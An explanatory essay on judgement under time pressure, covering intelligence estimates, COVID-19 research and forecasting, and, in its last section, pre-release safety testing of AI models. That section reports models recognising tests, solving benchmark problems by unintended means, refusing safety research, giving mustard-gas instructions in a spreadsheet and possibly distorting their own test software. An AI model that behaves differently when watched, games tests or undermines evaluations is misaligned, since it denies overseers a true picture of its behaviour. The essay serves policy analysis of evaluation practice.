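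Intelligence analysts usually do much better than this. The strategic analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were rarely wrong and tended to be too cautious, whereas the Iraq estimate was far too confident on its most important question.

The comparison has limits because Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts of events that later happened or did not, so the analysts could learn from the results. Analysts of Iraq's weapons were describing existing conditions that were hidden from them, and after 1998 they had no reliable way to check their judgements. An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show whether errors share a cause. If 6% of unrelated judgements are wrong, a set of fifty will contain about three errors. But if many of the fifty rest on one assumption about Saddam Hussein and that assumption is wrong, they may all be wrong.

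Senior analysts in that unit distinguished likely events from unlikely ones better than junior analysts did. However, officials at the CIA's training school told Senate staff that managers review a new analyst's work carefully but often only edit a senior analyst's work.

### Counting viewpoints in a crisis

Broader evidence on whether pressure narrows people's thinking comes from the messages that governments send during crises. Psychologists score a text for *integrative complexity*, meaning how many viewpoints it recognises and how far it combines them. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and these invented sentences illustrate three of its levels:

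- **Score 1:** "They are moving troops because they want war."
- **Score 3:** "They may want war, or they may be afraid that we do."
- **Score 5:** "They may be afraid of us, and if we mobilise to deter them, we could cause the attack we fear."

By this standard, the Iraq estimate used boxes to recognise another view of the tubes but did not work out what that view meant for its main conclusion.

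In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of the reasoning in diplomatic messages from five crises. Complexity was lower in the two crises that ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully. It fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax but rose during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though the American and Soviet governments had less than two weeks to settle their dispute after President Kennedy learned of the missiles. A short deadline therefore does not always make people's reasoning simpler.

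It is less clear that simple thinking led to war. A government that has already decided to fight has little reason to write balanced messages, so the decision may explain the low score. Governments also write diplomatic notes to persuade or threaten, and a leader's thinking may be more complex than his writing. Five crises, chosen partly for how they ended, are too few to settle the matter.

A high score does not make a view correct either. Tetlock and Anthony Tyler later found that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, spoke about Nazi Germany in simpler terms than the politicians who favoured appeasement. He spoke just as simply when he opposed self-government for India.

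### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

American intelligence agencies did much better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They began warning allied governments in autumn 2021, while French and German officials remained doubtful. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, and Russian troops crossed the border six days later.

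The same agencies were badly wrong about what would happen next. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Angus King recalled being told that it would take three days. Ukrainian forces held the city, and by early April the Russians had withdrawn from the area around it.

Both judgements came from the same agencies in the same months, so a difference in time pressure is unlikely to explain why only one was right. Russia could not hide a force of well over 100,000 soldiers, and satellite images allowed analysts to check what other sources reported. The analysts had no such way to see how hard the Ukrainians would fight or how badly the Russian army would perform. Scott Berrier, who then led the DIA, told senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight. In August 2021 the Afghan government had collapsed much faster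 than the agencies expected, and that experience may have misled them, as recent experience had after 1991.

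## Research and forecasts in the first year of COVID-19

COVID-19 put medical researchers under severe time pressure while the disease, its treatment and the public response kept changing. Analysts wrote the Iraq estimate in similar conditions, but it was a single document. Scientists published thousands of papers on COVID-19 within months, and many journals print the dates they received and accepted each paper. Researchers could therefore compare hurried papers with ordinary ones from the same journals.

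### How journals sped up

Medical journals usually send a paper to outside experts before accepting it. These experts criticise the paper and recommend changes or rejection. This peer review is the main formal scrutiny that research receives. Horbach (2020), in *Pandemic Publishing*, compared the speed of 14 medical journals before and during the pandemic. He found that the average time from submission to publication fell by 49% for papers on coronaviruses, from 117 days to 60. Their average time in review fell from 96 days to 51. Papers on other subjects took about as long as before.

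Changes in speed varied widely between journals. In Horbach's figures, *Eurosurveillance* cut the whole process from 168 days to 10, while *Viruses* stayed at 37 days and four journals took longer to review papers. The sample included papers on older coronaviruses and related diseases, so some of the slow papers may have had little to do with the pandemic. A larger comparison, *Covid-19 refereeing duration and impact in major medical journals*, reports that COVID-19 papers submitted in 2020 went through review about twice as fast as other papers.

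Part of the acceleration may be due to letters and commentaries, which an editor can accept without outside review. Horbach did not separate these from full studies. According to *A Review of COVID-19-Related Publications and Lag Times*, only 28% of the COVID-19 articles in general medical journals in the first half of 2020 were original research.

Faster review can also be as thorough as slower review because, as with patent applications, much of the delay is time in a queue. A journal can shorten the queue without reducing the hours that reviewers spend reading. One Royal Society journal recruited 700 reviewers who promised to respond within 24 to 48 hours. Other changes did reduce scrutiny. *eLife*, for example, said it would ask authors for fewer additional experiments. The *Medical Journal of Australia* acknowledged that very fast review risked errors, but considered delay a much greater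 danger.

### Whether the hurried papers were worse

For *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), Jung, Di Santo and colleagues searched for every clinical study of the disease published in English by 14 May 2020 and found 686 that met their criteria. They matched 539 of these with a paper of the same study type published in the same journal about a year earlier. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the earlier ones.

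Two reviewers then scored each paper against standard checklists. Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 out of 5 for COVID-19 and 4.3 for the earlier papers. Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, averaged 5.8 out of 8 for COVID-19 and 7.1 for the earlier papers. The gap was similar for case–control studies, which compare people with and without a condition. Diagnostic studies of COVID-19 also did worse, but the paper's figures for them conflict. It reports a low risk of bias in 12 of the 53 matched COVID-19 studies, but in only 4 of the full set of 63.

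The scores for case series show where the papers fell short.

| Criterion | COVID-19 papers that met it | Earlier papers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound selection of patients | 42% | 62% |
| Reliable record of exposure or treatment | 76% | 93% |
| Reliable record of the outcome | 81% | 93% |
| Long enough follow-up | 57% | 97% |
| Enough detail in the report | 76% | 85% |

Each criterion is worth one point, so the differences on individual criteria add up to the gap of about one point between the average scores. Follow-up accounts for 40% of that gap, and for about 30% of the gap in cohort studies. Nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020, so some of the shortfall in follow-up was unavoidable in studies published that early. Researchers had more control over how they chose patients and how much detail they reported, although it was hard to keep good records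 in hospitals where many patients were dying.

Study type explains none of these gaps, because Jung and colleagues compared COVID-19 papers with other papers of the same type. It does help explain why the early evidence as a whole was so weak. Of the 686 COVID-19 papers, 55% were case series and only six were randomised trials, which give the most reliable evidence about treatments. Comparisons that do not match papers by type combine the effect of study type with differences in quality between studies of the same type. For instance, *Following the science* examined four leading medical journals and rated 33% of COVID-19 papers and 73% of other papers from the same months as having a low risk of bias. Some of that 40-point difference probably reflects the types of study that researchers could complete within weeks, but the two percentages are not enough to show how much.

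Matching by type was also imperfect. In the matched sample, 85% of the COVID-19 papers looked back at existing records, compared with 72% of the earlier papers. Excluding case series, 1.5% of the COVID-19 papers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 11.5% of the earlier papers.

The harm from fast reviews is harder to estimate. The checklists mostly measure how researchers designed and carried out a study before submitting it to a journal. A hasty reviewer may let a weak study through but does not cause flaws such as short follow-up. Jung and colleagues report that papers accepted in less than 13 days scored lower than slower ones. But this comparison contains 256 cohort studies, and only 199 in their sample were about COVID-19, so it must include papers from before the pandemic. The difference may just reflect their finding that COVID-19 papers were both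 accepted faster and weaker.

### The Surgisphere papers

The most notorious failure of the period was one of verification. On 1 May 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of heart disease and COVID-19 that used hospital records from Surgisphere, a small American company. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a much larger study from the same source on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The study reportedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. The reported death rate in hospital was 18% for patients given hydroxychloroquine alone and 9% for those given neither it nor the related drug chloroquine. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was still about a third higher with hydroxychloroquine.

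Governments and health bodies acted on the result within days. On 25 May the World Health Organization announced that it had suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its international drug trial, and two days later France withdrew permission for hospitals to use the drug against COVID-19.

Outside readers noticed problems almost as quickly. The paper reported 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by 21 April, when all of Australia had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. On 28 May more than a hundred researchers sent the authors and the journal an open letter that listed this and other oddities and asked for an independent check of the data. Some of the authors then arranged an outside audit, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full data, saying its agreements with hospitals prevented it. Both journals retracted their papers on 4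 June, 13 days after the *Lancet* paper appeared and 34 days after the earlier one.

Haste probably contributed. The *Lancet* paper used outcomes up to 21 April, so writing and review took at most 31 days. But more time would not necessarily have exposed the problem, because peer reviewers rarely see the original records and usually take it on trust that they exist. They can check whether the conclusions follow from the data, but not usually whether the data are real. Surgisphere's founder was a co-author of both papers, and the other co-authors had not had access to the raw records. Like the analysts who relied on Curveball, they reasoned carefully from a source that nobody had vetted. Contacting a few of the 671 hospitals would have taken only days.

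The pandemic also helped to expose the error. Retractions often take years, and an obscure paper with the same faults might have stood much longer. Many experts read this one closely because it affected the treatment of thousands of patients and the future of several trials, but they did so only after the World Health Organization and France had acted on it.

### Preprints and their published versions

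A *preprint* is a paper that its authors post online before a journal has finished reviewing it. Many scientists worried that doctors and journalists would rely on preprints whose conclusions later changed. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) checked for such changes in 184 preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four readers compared each preprint's abstract with the journal's version.

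Most main conclusions survived from preprint to journal publication. A main conclusion changed substantially in 15 of the 87 COVID-19 papers (17.2%) and 7 of the 97 others (7.2%). Only one of the 184 papers contradicted its preprint. Because the numbers are so small, the ten-point difference between the groups is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 20 points. The COVID-19 papers changed somewhat more even though there was less time to revise them. They took a median of 19 days to go from preprint to journal, compared with 101 days for the others.

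This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because journals had at the time published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints on the two servers that Brierley and colleagues studied. The other 96% included work still under review and work that no journal would ever accept. Later evidence covers a larger share of preprints, but only for randomised trials. According to *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, journals eventually published 119 of 152 trial preprints from 2021, and the main conclusion changed in only two of them.

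A conclusion that stays the same from preprint to published paper may still be wrong, because reviewers can miss errors. The Surgisphere papers, for example, passed review at two of the world's most prestigious journals. Comparing the two versions measures how much changed during publication, and a small change could mean either that the preprint was sound or that the review was weak.

### Experts' forecasts in April 2020

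Meanwhile, journalists were asking experts how bad the pandemic would get. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) put four such questions to 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, epidemiologists, clinicians and mathematical modellers, and to 2,086 members of the public. Almost all answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. For each question, they gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the correct answer. The last two columns show how often the ranges contained it, for the experts and for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

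| Question | Experts' median guess | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% |

Well-calibrated experts would have scored about 75% over many separate questions. These experts fell well short on all four, so they seem to have been overconfident. But like the 40 recessions of 2009, the four questions were not separate tests, since a bad winter wave would raise both deaths and infections. If the year had ended with 35,000 deaths, the same ranges would probably have looked much better calibrated. Three of the four outcomes are also estimates that depend on a later study of how deadly the virus was.

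The comparison with the public is more robust, because the same surprises affected both groups. The experts' ranges contained the answer at least twice as often as the public's on every question, and their median guesses were closer to the outcome. Expertise was therefore still valuable in a new and fast-changing situation, even though the experts were overconfident.

Specialists in infectious disease also had trouble forecasting only days ahead. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American modellers on 16 and 17 March 2020. The group's combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would have reported between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. The reported total was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered likely.

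Exponential growth makes large forecasting errors easy to make. If cases double every three days, they multiply by about 650 in four weeks. If they double every four days, they multiply by 128, so a forecaster who mistakes one doubling time for the other will be wrong by a factor of five. Early in an epidemic, with few tests available, nobody can measure the doubling time precisely, so much of the error in the best guess is unavoidable. Overconfidence is easier to avoid, since a forecaster who knows how uncertain the doubling time is can give a wider range.

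Forecasters sometimes overestimate epidemics. Published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high, and only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the common fault is giving too narrow a range. The intelligence analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied instead expressed too much uncertainty, possibly because they had to answer for their forecasts, whereas experts who filled in an informal survey had little to lose by being wrong.

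Statistical models did not clearly outperform people. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies of short-term COVID-19 forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain. People tended to be better at predicting cases, and a combination of models was better at predicting deaths. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, which may be why a model could predict them fairly well from existing figures.

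### Forecasts of social trends

Social scientists had more time than epidemiologists, but the world they studied had also changed abruptly. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) invited teams of researchers to predict 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first round, which began in May 2020, 86 teams received more than three years of past data and forecast the following 12 months.

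The project compared these forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a "random walk" that starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen in the past. The social scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. Overall, they were no more accurate than the average forecast from 802 ordinary Americans, although they did better on four measures. By contrast, Singapore's economic forecasters beat a simple model by more than usual during the pandemic.

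Many teams seem to have started from the latest figures and expected little change. Several measures then moved sharply in the first six months and drifted back towards normal in the next six. As a result, the forecasts were less accurate for the near future than for later months, the reverse of the usual pattern. Some of these movements were impossible to foresee. George Floyd's murder by a police officer on 25 May 2020 led to huge protests, which may explain why measures of bias against Black Americans were so hard to predict.

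In November 2020 the teams saw how their May forecasts had turned out and could revise them, and new teams could join. For November to April, the revised forecasts of teams that took part in both rounds had an average error about a fifth lower than their May forecasts. But they were no better than the forecasts of the new teams, which had the same data and no earlier forecast to correct. The improvement therefore seems to have come from six more months of data rather than from the original teams seeing their own mistakes.

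More accurate teams tended to base their forecasts on past data instead of theory or intuition alone, and use simpler statistical models. They were also more likely to include someone who had published on the topic or competed in a forecasting tournament before. Teams that built the course of the pandemic into their forecasts were not significantly more accurate, and a team's confidence did not predict its accuracy. All these characteristics together explained only about 4% of the differences in accuracy, so they are a weak guide to which team to trust. The Forecasting Collaborative had no tournament from a calm year for comparison, so social scientists may be just as bad at predicting these trends in ordinary times.

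### How the RECOVERY trial saved time

Drug researchers can produce new evidence instead of waiting for it, as forecasters must. The RECOVERY trial, led from the University of Oxford, tested several treatments on patients in British hospitals. Its organisers began drafting the plan around 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. On 5 June, one day after the Surgisphere retractions, they announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received the steroid died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who received only the usual care.

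*Randomisation* did the most to make such quick results trustworthy. Suppose a drug has no effect, but doctors tend to give it to the sickest patients. Severe cases make up 60% of the patients who receive it and 30% of those who don't, and 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones die. The death rate is then 28% with the drug and 19% without it, so the drug wrongly appears harmful. A researcher using hospital records must find and measure every such difference between the groups, which takes time and may fail. In RECOVERY, a computer chose each patient's treatment at random, so in a large trial the groups would be similar even in ways nobody had thought to measure.

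The trial needed large numbers because the effects were modest. Among all patients in the dexamethasone comparison, 22.9% of the 2,104 given the drug died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 not given it. The difference of 2.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. In a trial of 200 patients divided in the same proportions, the margin would be more than 12 points, too wide to detect the benefit. Many researchers ran small trials anyway. Jung and colleagues counted 230 registered COVID-19 trials involving hydroxychloroquine by the end of June 2020. Doctors who divide patients among so many studies can learn very little despite a great deal of work.

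RECOVERY enrolled large numbers of patients by keeping its protocol simple. Staff in crowded wards could enrol a patient in minutes and completed only one short online follow-up form. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which is easy to record and leaves little room for interpretation. The trial used no placebos, because making and distributing them would have taken time. Doctors therefore knew which treatment their patients were receiving, but that knowledge is less likely to distort a count of deaths than a judgement about symptoms. The simple protocol also meant that the trial collected less detail on matters such as side effects and how the drugs worked.

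Existing hospital systems saved more time. The National Health Service already had research nurses in hospitals across the country and central records that showed whether a patient had died. The UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part, and 176 hospital organisations enrolled patients in the dexamethasone comparison. British researchers had also been running large, simple trials of heart attack treatments since the 1980s, so they already had a method to use.

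The organisers chose the trial's main outcome at the start, so they did not have to argue about what counted as success once results arrived. An independent committee checked the accumulating results, which the people running the trial could not see. The organisers could not set a target number of patients in March, because nobody knew how many there would be. They later set a target of at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone, still without knowing the results, and stopped enrolling patients in that group when they reached it.

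After the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine appeared, the British medicines regulator asked the RECOVERY trial to review the drug's safety. The trial's data monitoring committee looked at the trial data and found no reason to stop, so RECOVERY went on enrolling patients while the World Health Organization's trial was on hold. By June, RECOVERY had a clear answer. Of the patients given hydroxychloroquine, 27% died, compared with 25% of those not given it. The result ruled out a large benefit but not a small harm.

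RECOVERY's organisers released their findings before peer review. Jung and colleagues note that they did so through the media and a preprint server. British hospitals began to use dexamethasone as a standard treatment on the day of the announcement, six days before other scientists could read the full results in the preprint. This was risky, but less so than relying on Surgisphere, because the trial's design, data collection and monitoring had provided much of the necessary checking before there were any results.

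However well prepared, a clinical trial needs enough patients to produce a clear result. A trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, had to stop after enrolling 237 of a planned 453 people because the city had brought its outbreak under control. That was too few to establish whether the drug worked.

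## Safety tests of AI models before release

A *pre-release evaluation* tests a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before the public can use it. These models can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Testers might check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive the people it works for. Outside testers often have a week or less to look for several different dangers. By comparison, the RECOVERY trial took 11 weeks to produce its first clear answer about one drug.

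Developers do much of the testing themselves and also give some outside organisations early access to their models. These include METR, a nonprofit; SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers; and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government. When a model comes out, the developer usually publishes a *system card*, a report that describes the tests and their results.

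### The steps of an evaluation

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that testers can have to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access shows them everything and lets them retrain the model. Most outside testers have worked through an online connection without seeing the developer's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

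Test results also depend on which version of a model testers get. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the safety screening at DNA suppliers. The version intended for release refused. A version without trained refusals usually found a known way past one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. Testers with only the release version would not have learned that the model could do this.

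The next step is to build tasks that are hard enough. SecureBio used four sets of questions and three sets of practical tasks, and its biologists also questioned the model themselves. New tasks can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes how a client asked a firm for a harder version of a cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, the firm would have had to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

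Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability with different instructions and software tools, which can change the result a great deal. In one test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

After the tests, someone has to read the transcripts of what the model did. This is the main chance to verify the results, because a low score may come from broken software and a high one from cheating. On a test of online research, Anthropic found 11 problems that Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved 8. Anthropic published this correction a month after releasing the model. Finally, the testers write up their findings and often agree with the developer on what they may publish.

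Testers who are short of time can still run the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that longer testing periods leave time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs, so testers in a hurry probably drop these steps first. The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate also relied on existing material when time was short.

Short testing periods also limit the number of runs, especially when several testers share one connection with a usage cap, which Axios reports is often the case. If a model does something dangerous in one interaction out of 1,000, a team with time for 300 runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5%.

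### How long testers have had

Most rows of the table rely on passages quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published testing periods. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and some spot checks, and advises readers to consult the originals. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the row for GPT-6 Astra comes from a SecureBio disclosure reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. "Red teamers" are people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

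| Model and release | Outside testers | Time for testing | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Not stated (recruitment began in August 2022) | System card |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before release | System card |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR |
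| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
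| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days | SecureBio |

The early and late rows of the table measure different things, so they don't establish a fall from months to days. The figure for GPT-4o covers the whole period in which a group of outsiders could try successive versions of the model, while the figure for Astra covers one organisation's formal assessment. Comparing each tester's own periods over time is fairer. METR's grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. AISI's fell from 8 days to 3 working days between two successive Claude Opus models, and SecureBio's fell from 8 calendar days to 6 within five months. Developers often don't publish testing periods, so these few cases can't establish a general trend, but they show that very short periods are common even for the most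 capable models.

OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five working days to assess Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation of a substantially new system often needs at least 20. Evaluators have little power to insist on that much time, because developers give them access voluntarily and can choose someone else next time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

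### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. These would have taken a long time to develop, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

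Apollo was short of time, but it might have finished in the days it had if the model had not recognised that it was being tested. Apollo needed new methods, and nobody knows whether another two weeks would have been enough to develop them. It avoided the overconfidence of the Iraq estimate, but Anthropic released the model without the judgement it had asked for.

AISI reached conclusions after three working days. It tested whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally, and compared the results with those of two earlier models.

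| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the first three rows of the table make that result harder to interpret. The model was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use when AISI asked it to, yet it mentioned being tested much less often. Not mentioning a test is therefore poor evidence that the model believed it was in real use. Apollo saw such remarks often, while AISI rarely did, so how often the model makes them probably depends on the kind of test or the version of the model.

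Extra runs do little to solve this problem. If the model that does something dangerous in one interaction out of 1,000 recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves safely in those, testers will see the behaviour in only one run out of 10,000. Their chance of missing it in 3,000 runs goes back up to 74%, the same as with 300 runs on a model that recognises no tests. If the model recognises every test, they will never see the behaviour.

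Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test to estimate how much that recognition affects its behaviour. It concluded that Opus 4.6 probably behaves a little worse in real use than in tests, but still much better than Opus 4.1, an older model. This method is more informative than repeating the same tests, though it relies on Anthropic having found the right internal signs.

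Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. It warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A model with hidden aims could also have used its access to distort the tests. Anthropic considered this risk small because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims of its own and because it had found no evidence of any. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic was relying in part on tests the model had helped to repair. AISI's results are useful here because it ran its own tests.

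One of Anthropic's most important judgements about Opus 4.6 was whether it had crossed the company's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher there. The model's test scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer simply rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of those surveyed thought the model could replace such a researcher with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it could with powerful enough tools. A separate internal team reviewed the capability findings before the chief executive and another senior official made the decision. Because the judgement was so uncertain, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which it published five days after the release.

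### Whether short tests have missed dangers

The best evidence that short tests do harm would be a model that passed a quick test and then failed a longer one of the same kind. Later checks of the models discussed here provide less clear evidence. AISI later confirmed that the findings from its three-day test seemed to hold for the final version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's improved checks for cheating lowered some of the model's scores by only a tenth to a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. None of these corrections revealed a new danger.

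For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried a new kind of test in which the model operated ordinary office programs. In one spreadsheet, the model gave detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic then ran the same tests on Opus 4.5, which it had released about two months earlier, and got similar results. The weakness had apparently gone unnoticed because nobody had built the right test. More time might have helped, but only if someone had thought to use it to build one.

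SecureBio used the period before GPT-5.6 Sol's release to measure what the model could do with OpenAI's filters switched off. It tested the model's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests about biology, while the best models refuse over 90%. This finding would have been more useful before any release, but nobody has established that a longer period before release would have changed the order of the tests.

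The harm done by short testing periods is mostly inferred from what testers had to leave out. It is hard to measure because other conditions changed at the same time. Models became more capable, and some tests became too easy to be informative. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, so more time on it would have revealed little about the model's limits. Models also got better at recognising tests, and many testers still had only black-box access. A weak evaluation in 2026 could be due to any of these factors rather than a lack of time. Researchers could isolate the effect of time by giving two equally skilled teams the same model and the same access, one for a week and the other for two months.

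### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that the last week before release is only a small part of their testing. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest score any version achieved for each dangerous capability. It also ran about 2,400 automated investigations, in which another Claude model played the user, tried to provoke bad behaviour and graded the result. No team of people could hold and read that many conversations in a few days. AISI's confirmation also suggests that testers can learn a lot from a nearly final version.

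This reply is good when the existing tests are still hard enough and the question is what a model can do, but it is weaker when the question is how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated investigations are bound to miss some very rare failures. In a recent exercise with deliberately misaligned models, the automated scores alone could not distinguish some dangerous models from merely unreliable ones, so people had to read the transcripts.

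According to Business Standard, Anthropic has noted that AI graders can overlook harmful information and favour long answers and models from their own developer. To reduce that last bias, Anthropic ran a smaller comparison with graders from three companies, and Opus 4.6 again did about as well as the best models from competitors. Automation can save a lot of time, but outsiders are still needed because they may think of tests that the developer's staff would not.

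### Longer and earlier tests

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to miclchen. Of the organisations named in the table, only METR clearly had access for that long, and only to GPT-5. METR received its first version of the model exactly 20 business days before the release and spent three weeks of that time working on it.

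A minimum testing period would at least stop evaluators from having to bargain over each day, but it is unclear which version of the model should start it. Apollo received a second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Restarting the 20 days for every new version would discourage developers from making improvements, including safety improvements, while never restarting them would let developers replace the model on day 19. A sensible compromise would be to restart the period only after major changes and to repeat a few key tests on the final version.

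Testing for 20 business days would take up 28 of the 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the company could work on its next model in the meantime. As with drug approvals, the right length also depends on what people would lose by waiting. Charnock and colleagues propose giving testers deeper access when a model is a bigger step forward, and a developer could set the length of testing in the same way. A minor update might need only a few days, while a model with new and dangerous abilities might need more than 20.

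Delaying only the public release of a model does not prevent harm from its earlier use by the developer's own staff. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can carry unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model is risky because somebody might steal it. AISI's tests of Opus 4.6, for example, were about sabotage inside an AI company, which could happen weeks before the public release. As aifuturesnotes argues in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a delay can even be counterproductive unless it also applies to development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps working with a model that outsiders know very little about.

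A fixed wait before internal use would close much of this gap. OpenAI took a step in that direction with Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as a coding assistant. The main drawback is that developers rely on their newest models for research, so they have a strong incentive to shorten the wait. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that a company had kept to it, since they can't see when internal use begins.

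Even a wait before internal use would come too late for dangers that arise during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Testing during training would also reduce the rush at the end, because evaluators could build their tasks and learn how to get the model's best performance months in advance. The RECOVERY trial benefited from similar preparation. But early results can go out of date. Anthropic found that different versions of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, so evaluators would still have to test the final one too.

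### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators could follow a model through training, talk to the people who build it and see how the company handles problems. They would have more time, and they would also learn more, which a minimum testing period cannot guarantee.

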